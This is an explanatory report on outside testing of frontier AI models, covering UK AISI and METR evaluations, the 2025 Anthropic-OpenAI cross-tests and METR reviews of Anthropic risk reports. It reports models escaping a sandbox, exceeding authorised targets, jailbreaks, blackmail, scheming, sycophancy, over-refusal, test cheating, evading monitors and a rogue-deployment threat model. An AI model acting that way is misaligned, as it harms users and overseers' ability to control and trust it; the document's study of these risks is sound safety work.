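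OpenAI, by contrast, tested both models in realistic browsing and workplace settings and found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, including getting around controls. The company also said that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in a cybersecurity test, compared with 0% for Astra, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Socket, which sells software security products, noted that OpenAI's launch announcement left out unfavourable outside findings that appeared in the system card.

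Both sets of results could be accurate, because a model can respect limits in an office task and ignore them in a simulated network. Most customers use Astra with the classifiers on, so UK AISI's 29.2% isn't an estimate of how often the released product would attack someone. But the test contradicts any general claim that Astra stays within its limits better than Sol, and the 0% covers only the situations OpenAI tested. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

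OpenAI restricted Astra's release based on its own findings. It rated Astra "Critical" because it saw the model escape from a protected browser and gain full control of a hardened operating system during its investigation. It then required safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. UK AISI's result is relevant to the risk of unauthorised actions, but OpenAI has not said that the result led to any particular safeguard.

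### Six hours with GPT-5.5's safeguards

An outside test had a more visible effect on GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public earlier in 2026. UK AISI found that the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI planned to reserve the most dangerous cyber abilities for vetted users and rely on safeguards to keep everyone else from using them. After six hours of expert red teaming, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many different requests.

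OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its other outside red teamers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that UK AISI could not properly test that version, and argued that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards were good enough.

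Blocking known jailbreaks is also an easier standard than resisting a new attack. UK AISI's team had just found a new attack in less than a working day, so another attempt on the final version would have taken little time and been informative.

UK AISI's early plan for testing shows why second attempts are hard to fit in. UK AISI described three tiers:

- **Light:** automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report
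- **Standard:** one to two weeks of testing, with methods tailored to the model and some expert red teaming
- **Elevated:** up to several weeks of full expert red teaming, sometimes with human uplift studies

A worrying result in one tier of tests triggers the next. If a lab gives outsiders only two weeks, a surprise in the light, automated tier can leave no time for the rest of the testing, including a retest after a fix. UK AISI also did not know how often the light tier would miss a danger that the deeper tests would catch. After such a miss, the automated results would look fine and nobody would start the next tier.

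### Effects on release decisions

The four tests had different relationships to the labs' own results:

| Test | Outside finding | Lab's own finding | Comparison | Known effect on the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheating prevents a robust time horizon | More misbehaviour than GPT-5.5, at a low rate | Same on behaviour, new on measurement | None |
| METR on Claude Opus 5.5 | Moderate gains; full automation of AI R&D unlikely | Far from replacing research staff | Same | None |
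| UK AISI on GPT-6 Astra | More unrequested attacks than Sol | Fewer unauthorised actions than Sol | Contrary, in different settings | None |
| UK AISI on GPT-5.5 | Universal jailbreak in six hours | Launch version blocks known severe jailbreaks | New | OpenAI changed the safeguards |

None of these tests is known to have delayed or stopped a release. OpenAI's 2025 account of its outside testing is meant to explain how such work has shaped deployment decisions, but in its examples the outsiders only improved the evidence behind releases that went ahead. Outside reviewers of gpt-oss led OpenAI to change how it carried out its adversarial training experiment. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biology experts tried their own scenarios on a helpful-only model and scored how much it would help a novice, and OpenAI included their judgments in its overall assessment.

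Outside testers have no power to stop a release, and the publication Transformer pointed out that companies have no obligation to listen to them. Testing late in development further limits their influence. METR tested Sol's final checkpoint. At that stage, a lab can still adjust filters or instructions, but it would need to postpone the launch to retrain the model.

However, the lack of visible changes is only weak evidence that the tests had no effect. METR's two evaluations didn't find anything that clearly called for a delay, at least on the capability questions it asked. A lab may also fix problems privately or test more carefully because it expects outsiders to look. UK AISI lists this incentive as an important benefit of independent evaluation. Its effect would be very hard to see from outside, because the lab would have fixed the faults before the evaluators arrived.

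### Estimating what outsiders add

A direct way to measure the value of an outside test would be to compare the faults it finds with those the lab finds. Suppose a lab finds 40 faults in a model and an outside team finds 15, including 10 that the lab also found. The outside test has added 5 faults, for a total of 45.

The overlap makes it possible to estimate how many faults both teams missed. The lab found 10 of the outsiders' 15 faults, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the faults in the model, its 40 faults imply a total of 60. Ecologists call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimate and use it to count animals from two rounds of trapping:

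*N* ≈ (*a* × *b*) / *m* = (40 × 15) / 10 = 60

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of faults the two teams found, *m* is the number both found, and *N* is the estimated total. If there are 60 faults, the two teams together missed 15. The lab's team missed 20, and the outsiders found five of those, or a quarter.

The estimate is rough because the counts are small. An approximate 95% interval for the total runs from the 45 known faults to about 75, so the number that both teams missed could be between zero and about 30.

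Nobody can do this calculation from what labs and evaluators publish. It requires both teams to test the same version of the model, use the same definition of a fault and write down the faults they find before sharing them. OpenAI reported Sol's misbehaviour as a share of ordinary coding tasks, while METR published examples and three versions of a time horizon. UK AISI's Astra result is a percentage of runs, and METR's main conclusion about Opus 5.5 is a judgment. Nobody can match these results fault by fault. A simple count would also give a universal jailbreak the same weight as a minor lapse, so the teams would need a separate calculation for each level of severity.

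Even with perfect lists, the estimate assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that the outsiders are as likely to find a fault the lab missed as one it found. This assumption can fail in several ways.

The two teams will tend to find the same faults if they use similar methods or if the lab tells the outsiders what it has found. In the example, an overlap of 14 would reduce the estimated total to about 43, and the teams would appear to have missed only two. OpenAI shared incidents and benchmark scores with METR before METR published its conclusions about Sol. This probably helped METR understand the model, but it would have spoiled such a comparison.

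Some faults may be invisible to both teams. Suppose the model has another 40 faults that appear only when it detects no sign of testing. Neither team finds any of them, so all three counts stay the same and the estimate is still 60, although the true total is 100.

The estimate can also be too high. If the lab leaves biology to outside specialists and concentrates on cyberattacks itself, the two lists will hardly overlap. An overlap of two faults would give an estimate of 300, mostly because the teams had divided up the work. The calculation therefore makes more sense within one field that both teams have searched thoroughly.

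A lab could avoid some of these problems by planting faults in a model. If it trained 20 known faults into a test copy and outsiders found 12, it could directly estimate that they catch 60% of faults of that kind. The lab could give its own staff the same test, as long as they didn't know what it had planted. The main difficulty would be making the planted faults as hard to find as those that arise naturally in training.

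## Labs testing each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models. Both companies published their results on 27 August, and OpenAI (2025) described the exercise as the first of its kind. Two expert teams tested each model, so the results give some idea of what a second team adds.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer directly. The two Claude models can do either. Each company used the other's public API, and both agreed to relax some of the filters around their models. The results therefore apply to the models rather than to products such as ChatGPT, which can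 have extra instructions and filters.

All six models are out of date. OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the results appeared. By December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on new models, included GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's newer models include Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. The 2025 results are now mainly useful as evidence about peer testing.

### Anthropic's automated auditor

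Anthropic did most of its work with an automated auditing agent, an AI model that tests another model by talking to it. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) started with 250 seed prompts, which told the auditor what kind of behaviour to look for and in what situation. The auditor, a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4, then wrote the target model's instructions, played the user and invented the files and tool results that the target saw.

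Claude Opus 4 also acted as the judge. It scored each conversation for behaviours such as helping with misuse, and it didn't know which model it was judging unless the model identified itself. The scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. If the auditor used the seeds evenly, each seed produced about five conversations, so the sample contains fewer independent tests than conversations. The researchers called the choice of seeds fairly arbitrary and warned that only clear differences between models are meaningful.

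In one published transcript, the auditor was supposed to test whether GPT-4.1 would resist a planned change to its goals, but it didn't carry out the scenario as intended. It found a different fault instead: GPT-4.1 agreed to move a 68-year-old widow's savings into risky investments with high fees and helped write a misleading sales pitch.

The judge's summary then misstated a rise in fees from about 0.97% to between 2.6% and 3.2% as an increase of more than three percentage points, when the difference is 1.6 to 2.2 points. GPT-4.1 had reached three points by adding other charges. The mistake doesn't excuse GPT-4.1's advice, but it is a reason for people to read the transcripts as well as the judge's summaries.

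### What Anthropic found

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the most willing to help with misuse. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, they helped simulated users look for nuclear materials and stolen identities, gave recipes for improvised bombs and advised on terrorist attacks. A direct request was usually enough, though the auditor sometimes had to try several times or offer a flimsy excuse. Claude Opus 4 showed many of the same behaviours but resisted more. Claude Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

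o3 was also the most likely to refuse harmless requests. It did so in about 4% of the conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In one case it repeatedly refused routine security work, including a request to review a document.

Bowman and colleagues found some sycophancy, or excessive agreement and praise, in every model and considered it a problem in all but o3. In the more extreme cases, which were especially common with Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, the models encouraged users who seemed to have delusions. The models usually disagreed at first and suggested that the user get help, but gave way after a few turns. A test that stopped after the first answer would have missed this. Even o3 supported a simulated cancer patient's increasingly implausible belief that an oncologist was poisoning them.

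All the models occasionally acted as whistleblowers, Opus 4 slightly more often than the others. In one scenario, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought and emailed journalists when executives tried to restore priority for luxury hotels. The auditor had given it a list of press contacts, so the test shows that GPT-4.1 could do this when the opportunity was obvious, but provides little evidence of how often it would in real use.

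Anthropic published no scores for self-preservation and deception because the auditor often failed to set up these complicated scenarios and the judge had trouble following them. In separate, hand-built scenarios, o3 used blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenarios for these two models, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for other models.

Anthropic also used SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task during an ordinary job without a monitoring model noticing. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their own test software, which didn't preserve hidden reasoning between turns and may have hurt the performance of o3 and o4-mini in particular.

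Overall, Anthropic concluded that no model was egregiously misaligned and that o3 and o4-mini were as well aligned as its own models or better. The detailed results support this more clearly for o3 than for o4-mini, which Bowman and colleagues elsewhere in the report group with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse on many measures, including misuse.

Anthropic also used a second auditing agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, which chose its own approach instead of following seed prompts. In its 50 investigations of each model, o3 no longer did better than the Claude models.

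### What OpenAI found

OpenAI relied more on fixed tests. It used several of them to examine the instruction hierarchy, which ranks whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. For example, the developer's instructions normally take priority over the user's.

| Test | Claude models | OpenAI models | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Both scored a perfect 1.000 | o3 also scored 1.000 | The top models can't be separated |
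| Conflicts between system and user instructions | Best results, slightly ahead of o3 | o3 strong, others further behind | Red teamers had found the attacks using OpenAI's models |
| Jailbreaks in StrongREJECT | Slightly below o3 and o4-mini | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 clearly weaker | Grading errors explain most of the gap between the reasoning models |
| Maths tutor told not to give answers | Sonnet 4 without reasoning far ahead of Opus 4 with it | o3 and o4-mini very strong | OpenAI left out its separate developer messages, which improve its models' scores |
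| Factual questions without web access | Refusals as high as 70% | More correct answers, but also more false ones | With web access, current models find such questions easy |
| Scheming | Sonnet 4 among the lowest rates, Opus 4 with reasoning among the highest | o3 among the lowest, o4-mini among the highest | OpenAI developed most scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models |

The jailbreak test used 60 prohibited questions, each in about 20 variations. An automatic grader gave each answer a badness score from 0 to 1, and OpenAI reported the average of 1 minus badness for the worst 10% of attempts. Claude was most vulnerable to questions that asked how people had done something harmful in the past.

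The grader made many mistakes, especially with Claude. In one case, a landlord asked for help hiding discrimination. Opus 4 listed legitimate ways to choose tenants and said the landlord had to treat applicants equally, but the grader counted this as a failure. After checking many of the errors by hand, OpenAI concluded that they accounted for most of the apparent gap between Claude and its own reasoning models.

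Grading mistakes do more damage when only the worst answers count. Suppose a model handles all 1,200 attempts safely, but the grader wrongly gives 60 of them (5%) the maximum badness score. If the worst 10% is drawn from the whole set, it contains 120 attempts, and half of them are false failures. The model scores about 0.5 when it should have scored 1.

Refusals also complicate the results on factual accuracy. On short questions, o3 and the two Claude models had roughly the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers, so Claude gave fewer false answers because it answered less often. For every 100 music questions, Sonnet 4 refused 81, answered about 5 correctly and got about 14 wrong.

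OpenAI designed the scheming tests with Apollo Research. In one of the 13 scenarios, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then had a strong reason to break the promise. In another, it faced an impossible programming task and could falsely claim to have finished. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times and averaged the results. An average can hide a serious weakness, because a model that schemes in 65% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 12 has the same 5% average as a model that schemes 5% of the time in every scenario. OpenAI therefore also counted the scenarios in which a model's scheming rate was below certain thresholds.

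When o3 planned to lie, it usually wrote this openly in its reasoning. Opus 4's reasoning tended to avoid words associated with deception, even when it was planning a misleading answer, which would make the model harder to monitor. Both models sometimes recognised that they were being tested.

### What the labs learned about their own models

Neither company named a serious fault in its own model that it hadn't already known about. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings on reasoning models confirmed its internal results. It said the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched areas it was already working on. It also valued tests of less familiar subjects, such as whistleblowing and spiritual language in very long conversations. Bowman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's results gave Anthropic new evidence about alignment, robustness and instruction following, but they didn't say which results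 were new.

The companies may have learned more than they published, since admitting that a competitor found a serious problem would be embarrassing. The reports show how the models behaved in particular tests, but they don't list the faults each company already knew about, so readers have only the companies' word that the exchange uncovered blind spots.

OpenAI said that GPT-5 was better at resisting misuse and less sycophantic. Anthropic reported significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.1. These claims are based on the companies' own tests. Neither company showed that its rival's findings had caused the improvements, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 only about a month after the exercise ended.

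The results on which the two companies agree are the most useful to an outside reader. Anthropic's auditor and OpenAI's jailbreak test used different methods, and both found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to misuse than o3. That agreement is stronger evidence than either company's exact scores.

### Tests tuned to the tester's own models

Each company mostly used tools it had developed for its own models, and this affected the results. Anthropic's main test software was optimised for Claude and didn't use OpenAI's standard system for calling tools. This almost certainly caused the clear tool-use errors that GPT-4o and o3 made in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic also had to leave out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it didn't work with the software.

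OpenAI's tests of conflicting instructions probably made Claude look better than it is. Human red teamers found the attacks by working with particular models, and OpenAI then replayed the same prompts to the others. An attack that works on GPT-4o may fail on Claude even if another attack, which nobody looked for, would succeed.

The companies also handled reasoning differently. Anthropic turned it off for Claude in the automated audit, so it compared o3 with reasoning to Claude without it. OpenAI usually left it on. It isn't clear that reasoning would have improved Claude's results in Anthropic's audit, because Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning than without it in OpenAI's tests.

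Even with the models' names hidden, a Claude judge may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. If Claude treats a harmful kind of answer as acceptable, the judge could also miss it in both companies' models. The companies could have had a Claude judge and a GPT judge score the same conversations, then asked people to review the disagreements, but neither reported doing this.

Access was also limited. Anthropic couldn't use tests that depended on a model's private reasoning, whereas OpenAI could publish extracts from Opus 4's reasoning. Neither company had early checkpoints or helpful-only versions of the other's models, so the exchange fell short of even the AL1 access level. The models were already public, so the tests couldn't affect their release.

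### A competitor's incentives

A rival lab has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to publish them. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, by Quiroz-Gutierrez, reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, has been calling since July 2026 for rivals to review models before release. In the version described in Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026), competitors would get early API access and publicly warn about any problem the developer didn't fix.

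In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published results that favoured the other. Anthropic rated OpenAI's o3 at least as highly as its own models, and OpenAI found Claude better at handling conflicts between system and user instructions. These findings are more credible than ones that favour the tester, but labs that test each other also have a reason to be lenient.

Suppose a lab gains 3 points by publishing a damaging finding about its rival's model, and the rival loses 5. If both labs publish, each ends up with −2, and if both hold back, each stays at 0. In a single exchange with no contact beforehand, publishing is always the better choice. A lab that publishes gets 3 instead of 0 if its rival holds back, and −2 instead of −5 if its rival publishes.

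This changes if the labs expect to test each other again or can see each other's findings first. Each can then respond to a harsh report with one of its own, so both may decide to soften their reports. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic said he hoped the tests would become a "regular practice", according to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*. More frequent tests would cover newer models, but they could also produce milder reports.

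Anthropic and OpenAI exchanged results before publication. Bowman and colleagues say this was to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings, a sensible precaution when each team is using unfamiliar models. There is no public evidence that either company softened its report, and both reports included embarrassing details, but readers can't compare them with earlier drafts. Agreeing on the tests in advance and publishing every result would make it harder to leave out bad news.

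The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI fear that evaluators working inside their companies could take proprietary information to competitors. In peer testing, the evaluators already work for a competitor. iAfrica reported that shortly after the 2025 tests, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes. A lab could also withdraw access to punish a critical report, though there is no evidence that Anthropic did so.

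Competition law is another concern. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has worried that cooperation between leading AI companies could violate antitrust law, according to SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*. On 20 September 2026, paying subscribers filed an antitrust class action after Amodei called on the industry to coordinate its pace of development and other executives expressed support. The lawsuit is about that proposal, not safety testing, but it gives company lawyers a reason to be careful about any agreement between rivals.

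### The attempt at a second exchange

Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic and their lawyers worked on a legally binding agreement for another round of tests. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks in September. According to SBS, each company would get API access to the other's commercially available models and promise not to keep the other's data. A person familiar with the talks didn't know whether the companies had completed the agreement before the Hugging Face break-in in July. Both companies declined to comment.

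*OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes the negotiations as still under way in September, but it relies on the same report by The Information. Neither a completed repeat nor a wider exchange involving other labs appears to have become public by December 2026. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* quotes Musk as saying that xAI's competitors had not accepted his plan.

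The companies have also cooperated in ways other than testing each other's models. OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety problems, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). In November, OpenAI chose four firms, none of them a rival lab, for the first stage of its new plans for outside assessment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

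Anthropic had expected coordinated exchanges to remain a small part of its safety testing because they take so much work to organise. Bowman and colleagues suggested that publishing the tests would be easier to scale, and Anthropic has been releasing SHADE-Arena and other materials for anyone to use. Outsiders can then run one lab's tests on another lab's models without an agreement between the labs.

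Independent testers can also compare the labs' models using their own tests. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, measured how often models cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings, though it developed 12 of its new benchmarks with Nvidia, which also makes AI models.

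## Outside review of a lab's own risk assessment

The tests that Anthropic and OpenAI ran on each other's models show what a model does in particular situations, but not how much danger it poses inside the company that built it. That danger also depends on who uses the model, what systems it can reach and how closely staff monitor it. Anthropic covers these questions in its risk reports and has let METR review several of the reports since 2025.

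### From the lab's argument to the reviewer's verdict

The lab first writes its own case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from any remaining misalignment. Anthropic supports each claim separately. For the claim about unnoticed misalignment, it cites its experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, how it trained the models in question, and the results of its alignment tests.

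The lab then gives the reviewer the unredacted text and some of the evidence behind it. The reviewer has to decide whether the conclusion is right and, separately, whether the report's evidence and reasoning support it. METR checks whether the lab has given enough information and analysed it rigorously, and recommends improvements.

The reasoning needs checking because a risk estimate combines several judgments. Suppose a lab puts the chance of severe hidden misalignment at 2% and the chance that its safeguards would then fail at 30%. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 0.6%. But a model that can hide its goals from the lab's tests may also be good at evading the lab's monitors. If the safeguards would fail against such a model 80% of the time, the risk is 1.6%. Anthropic makes some allowance for this by considering its safeguards likely to prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment it knows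 about, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is pervasive and unknown.

The August report also includes a review by Claude, but this is not an outside opinion on the safety of Claude models. Under the safety policy Anthropic revised in February 2026, the company plans a risk report every three to six months and says it will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public review from outside, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request an outside review, but it had not done so for the August report when Zvi examined it in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

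### The sabotage reports

METR published its first review of this kind, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025. Anthropic's pilot report assessed sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. According to the review, Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and that the same assessment would apply to future models within a stated scope, so it would not need a completely new case for every similar model. METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts.

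METR thought the exercise came much closer than earlier work to the rigorous, open scrutiny it wanted for developers' claims, but acknowledged that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. A reviewer who works from a lab's documents can spot weak inferences but is unlikely to notice evidence the lab left out. METR also wanted outsiders to make their own assessments, which might start from different dangers from those the lab chose to cover.

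METR had more evidence of its own when it reviewed the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. It used its measurement of the model's time horizon and preliminary results from several unreleased evaluations, along with the system card, other outside research and non-public material from Anthropic (METR, 2026). METR had collected the time-horizon data for other purposes, but the data informed its view of what recent Claude models could do and how often they cheated.

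Anthropic changed the report while METR was reviewing it. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and then a revised version it received on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text along the same lines. METR published both reviews with an appendix on the differences between them, so readers can see how its assessment changed, which they can't do with its summary of the Opus 5.5 test.

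### A sound conclusion with inadequate evidence

The May 2026 review was more critical. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with this conclusion but did not think the report adequately supported it.

Anthropic's evidence included an internal survey about how staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way the survey framed them. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

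METR also found that Anthropic's summary had mistakenly counted one person's missing answer to a survey question as a negative one. The survey's small sample matters more than this mistake. Suppose 20 randomly chosen researchers are asked whether a model could replace a colleague, and all 20 say no. The 95% upper bound on the share of all researchers who would say yes is about 14%. If only 19 had answered and all said no, the bound would be about 15%. The mistake is still worrying because it made the evidence look more favourable to the company, and someone who read only the published summary could not have noticed it.

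METR objected that Anthropic's overall argument concentrated on whether a model could fully automate research, when AI could speed up the development of more dangerous models long before that. A lab could correctly conclude that its model cannot replace its researchers and still miss that the model is greatly speeding up their work.

METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the evidence in the original report alone. It accepted it because METR's own evaluations had since indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do R&D in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating one of those fields. The absence of reports is fairly weak evidence, since a company might not announce such an advance, but METR's test results did not depend on Anthropic's survey.

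METR recommended larger surveys with better framing and more detailed answer options, and other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers the changes Anthropic planned to make. In it, METR noted that the report still relied substantially on non-public material, including research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this material through other work with Anthropic. It did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out of the public report.

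### Four companies in one assessment

A review of a lab's report starts with the dangers the lab chose to discuss. In November 2025, METR (2025) announced a plan to start instead with its own question of whether the AI industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. It would assess each company rather than a single model, and combine the results.

METR published the pilot, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and each gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, and to non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI within the company, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which of their non-public information it could disclose, METR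 wrote the public report.

METR investigated whether AI agents working inside the labs could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into three parts:

- **Means:** what harmful actions the agents were capable of
- **Motive:** whether they might try such actions
- **Opportunity:** whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards

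METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. The agents lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring, so a company that looked seriously for it would have had a good chance of stopping it. METR expected agents to become substantially better at this within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

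The finding is hard to apply to any one company. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies on safety or capability, so a reader can't tell whether they were equally exposed or one was much more exposed than the others.

The pilot gave METR more editorial freedom than its earlier work. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole and saw a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. But METR let any company leave without public notice until that company had approved the use of its information. If a fifth company had joined and then dropped out after seeing an embarrassing private report, the public would not know. There is no evidence that this happened, but if companies with poor results were the most likely to leave, the industry-wide conclusion could look better than the evidence METR saw.

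METR was unusually open about how much it valued good relations with the companies. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. Each decision may have been reasonable, but together they make the report a better guide to METR's main conclusion than to the companies' conduct.

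### The August report and the factor of two

Anthropic's 186-page August report, covering February to July 2026, was less reassuring than the previous one. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. It rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but with less confidence than before, partly because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

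METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report with very different levels of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR's conclusions did not change during the company's check. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi summarized the result as criticism of the methodology combined with agreement that the risk was low.

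METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on a much larger investigation. Anthropic had shared a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated R&D.

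The disagreement was partly about how Anthropic described its evidence. Publicly, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speedup, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

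Both descriptions are accurate, but they give readers different impressions. If the errors in an estimate of 1.97 are symmetrical, there is nearly an even chance that the true figure is above two. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but not make it negligible. The public wording omitted this uncertainty, and METR could point out the omission only because it had seen both versions.

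### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

The larger investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to try to establish whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and what might slow it down. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but received free tokens (units of model use), which it used mainly for data analysis.

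Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it could examine:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers
- records of computing power and of improvements in training efficiency
- staff numbers and the share of progress due to particular people
- internal surveys, code output and spending on AI agents
- documents about research that AI had done autonomously

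METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, but could not ask about particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a few pieces of information. Two Anthropic researchers spent substantial time collecting data and discussing the analysis. METR believed these two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. The investigation would not have been possible without their help, but METR had to rely on them to understand the company's data.

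METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. Its team did not completely agree. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates.

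The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = (points gained per year after October 2025) / (points gained per year before)

METR estimated that the score was now rising 1.9 times as fast as before, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a year of work produces as much progress as almost 23 months did before, with an interval of 18 to about 34 months.

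The interval doesn't capture all the uncertainty, because METR also had to choose how to do the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that alternative choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. The acceleration is a ratio, so it depends as much on the earlier rate as on the recent one. If the index now rises by 19 points a year, the acceleration is 1.9 if the earlier rate was 10 points a year, but 1.4 if it was 13.6.

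METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would exaggerate its later improvement. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. The first explanation would imply a moderate acceleration, and the second a large one.

Much of the evidence for acceleration also came from models that outsiders could not test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Zvi argues that the public models alone could look like a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. He writes that adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about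 1.7, in an earlier system card, to 1.9.

METR's September test, which covered only Opus 5.5, suggested a more moderate improvement. The two results are compatible, since moderate improvements from one model to the next can add up to faster progress if they come more often.

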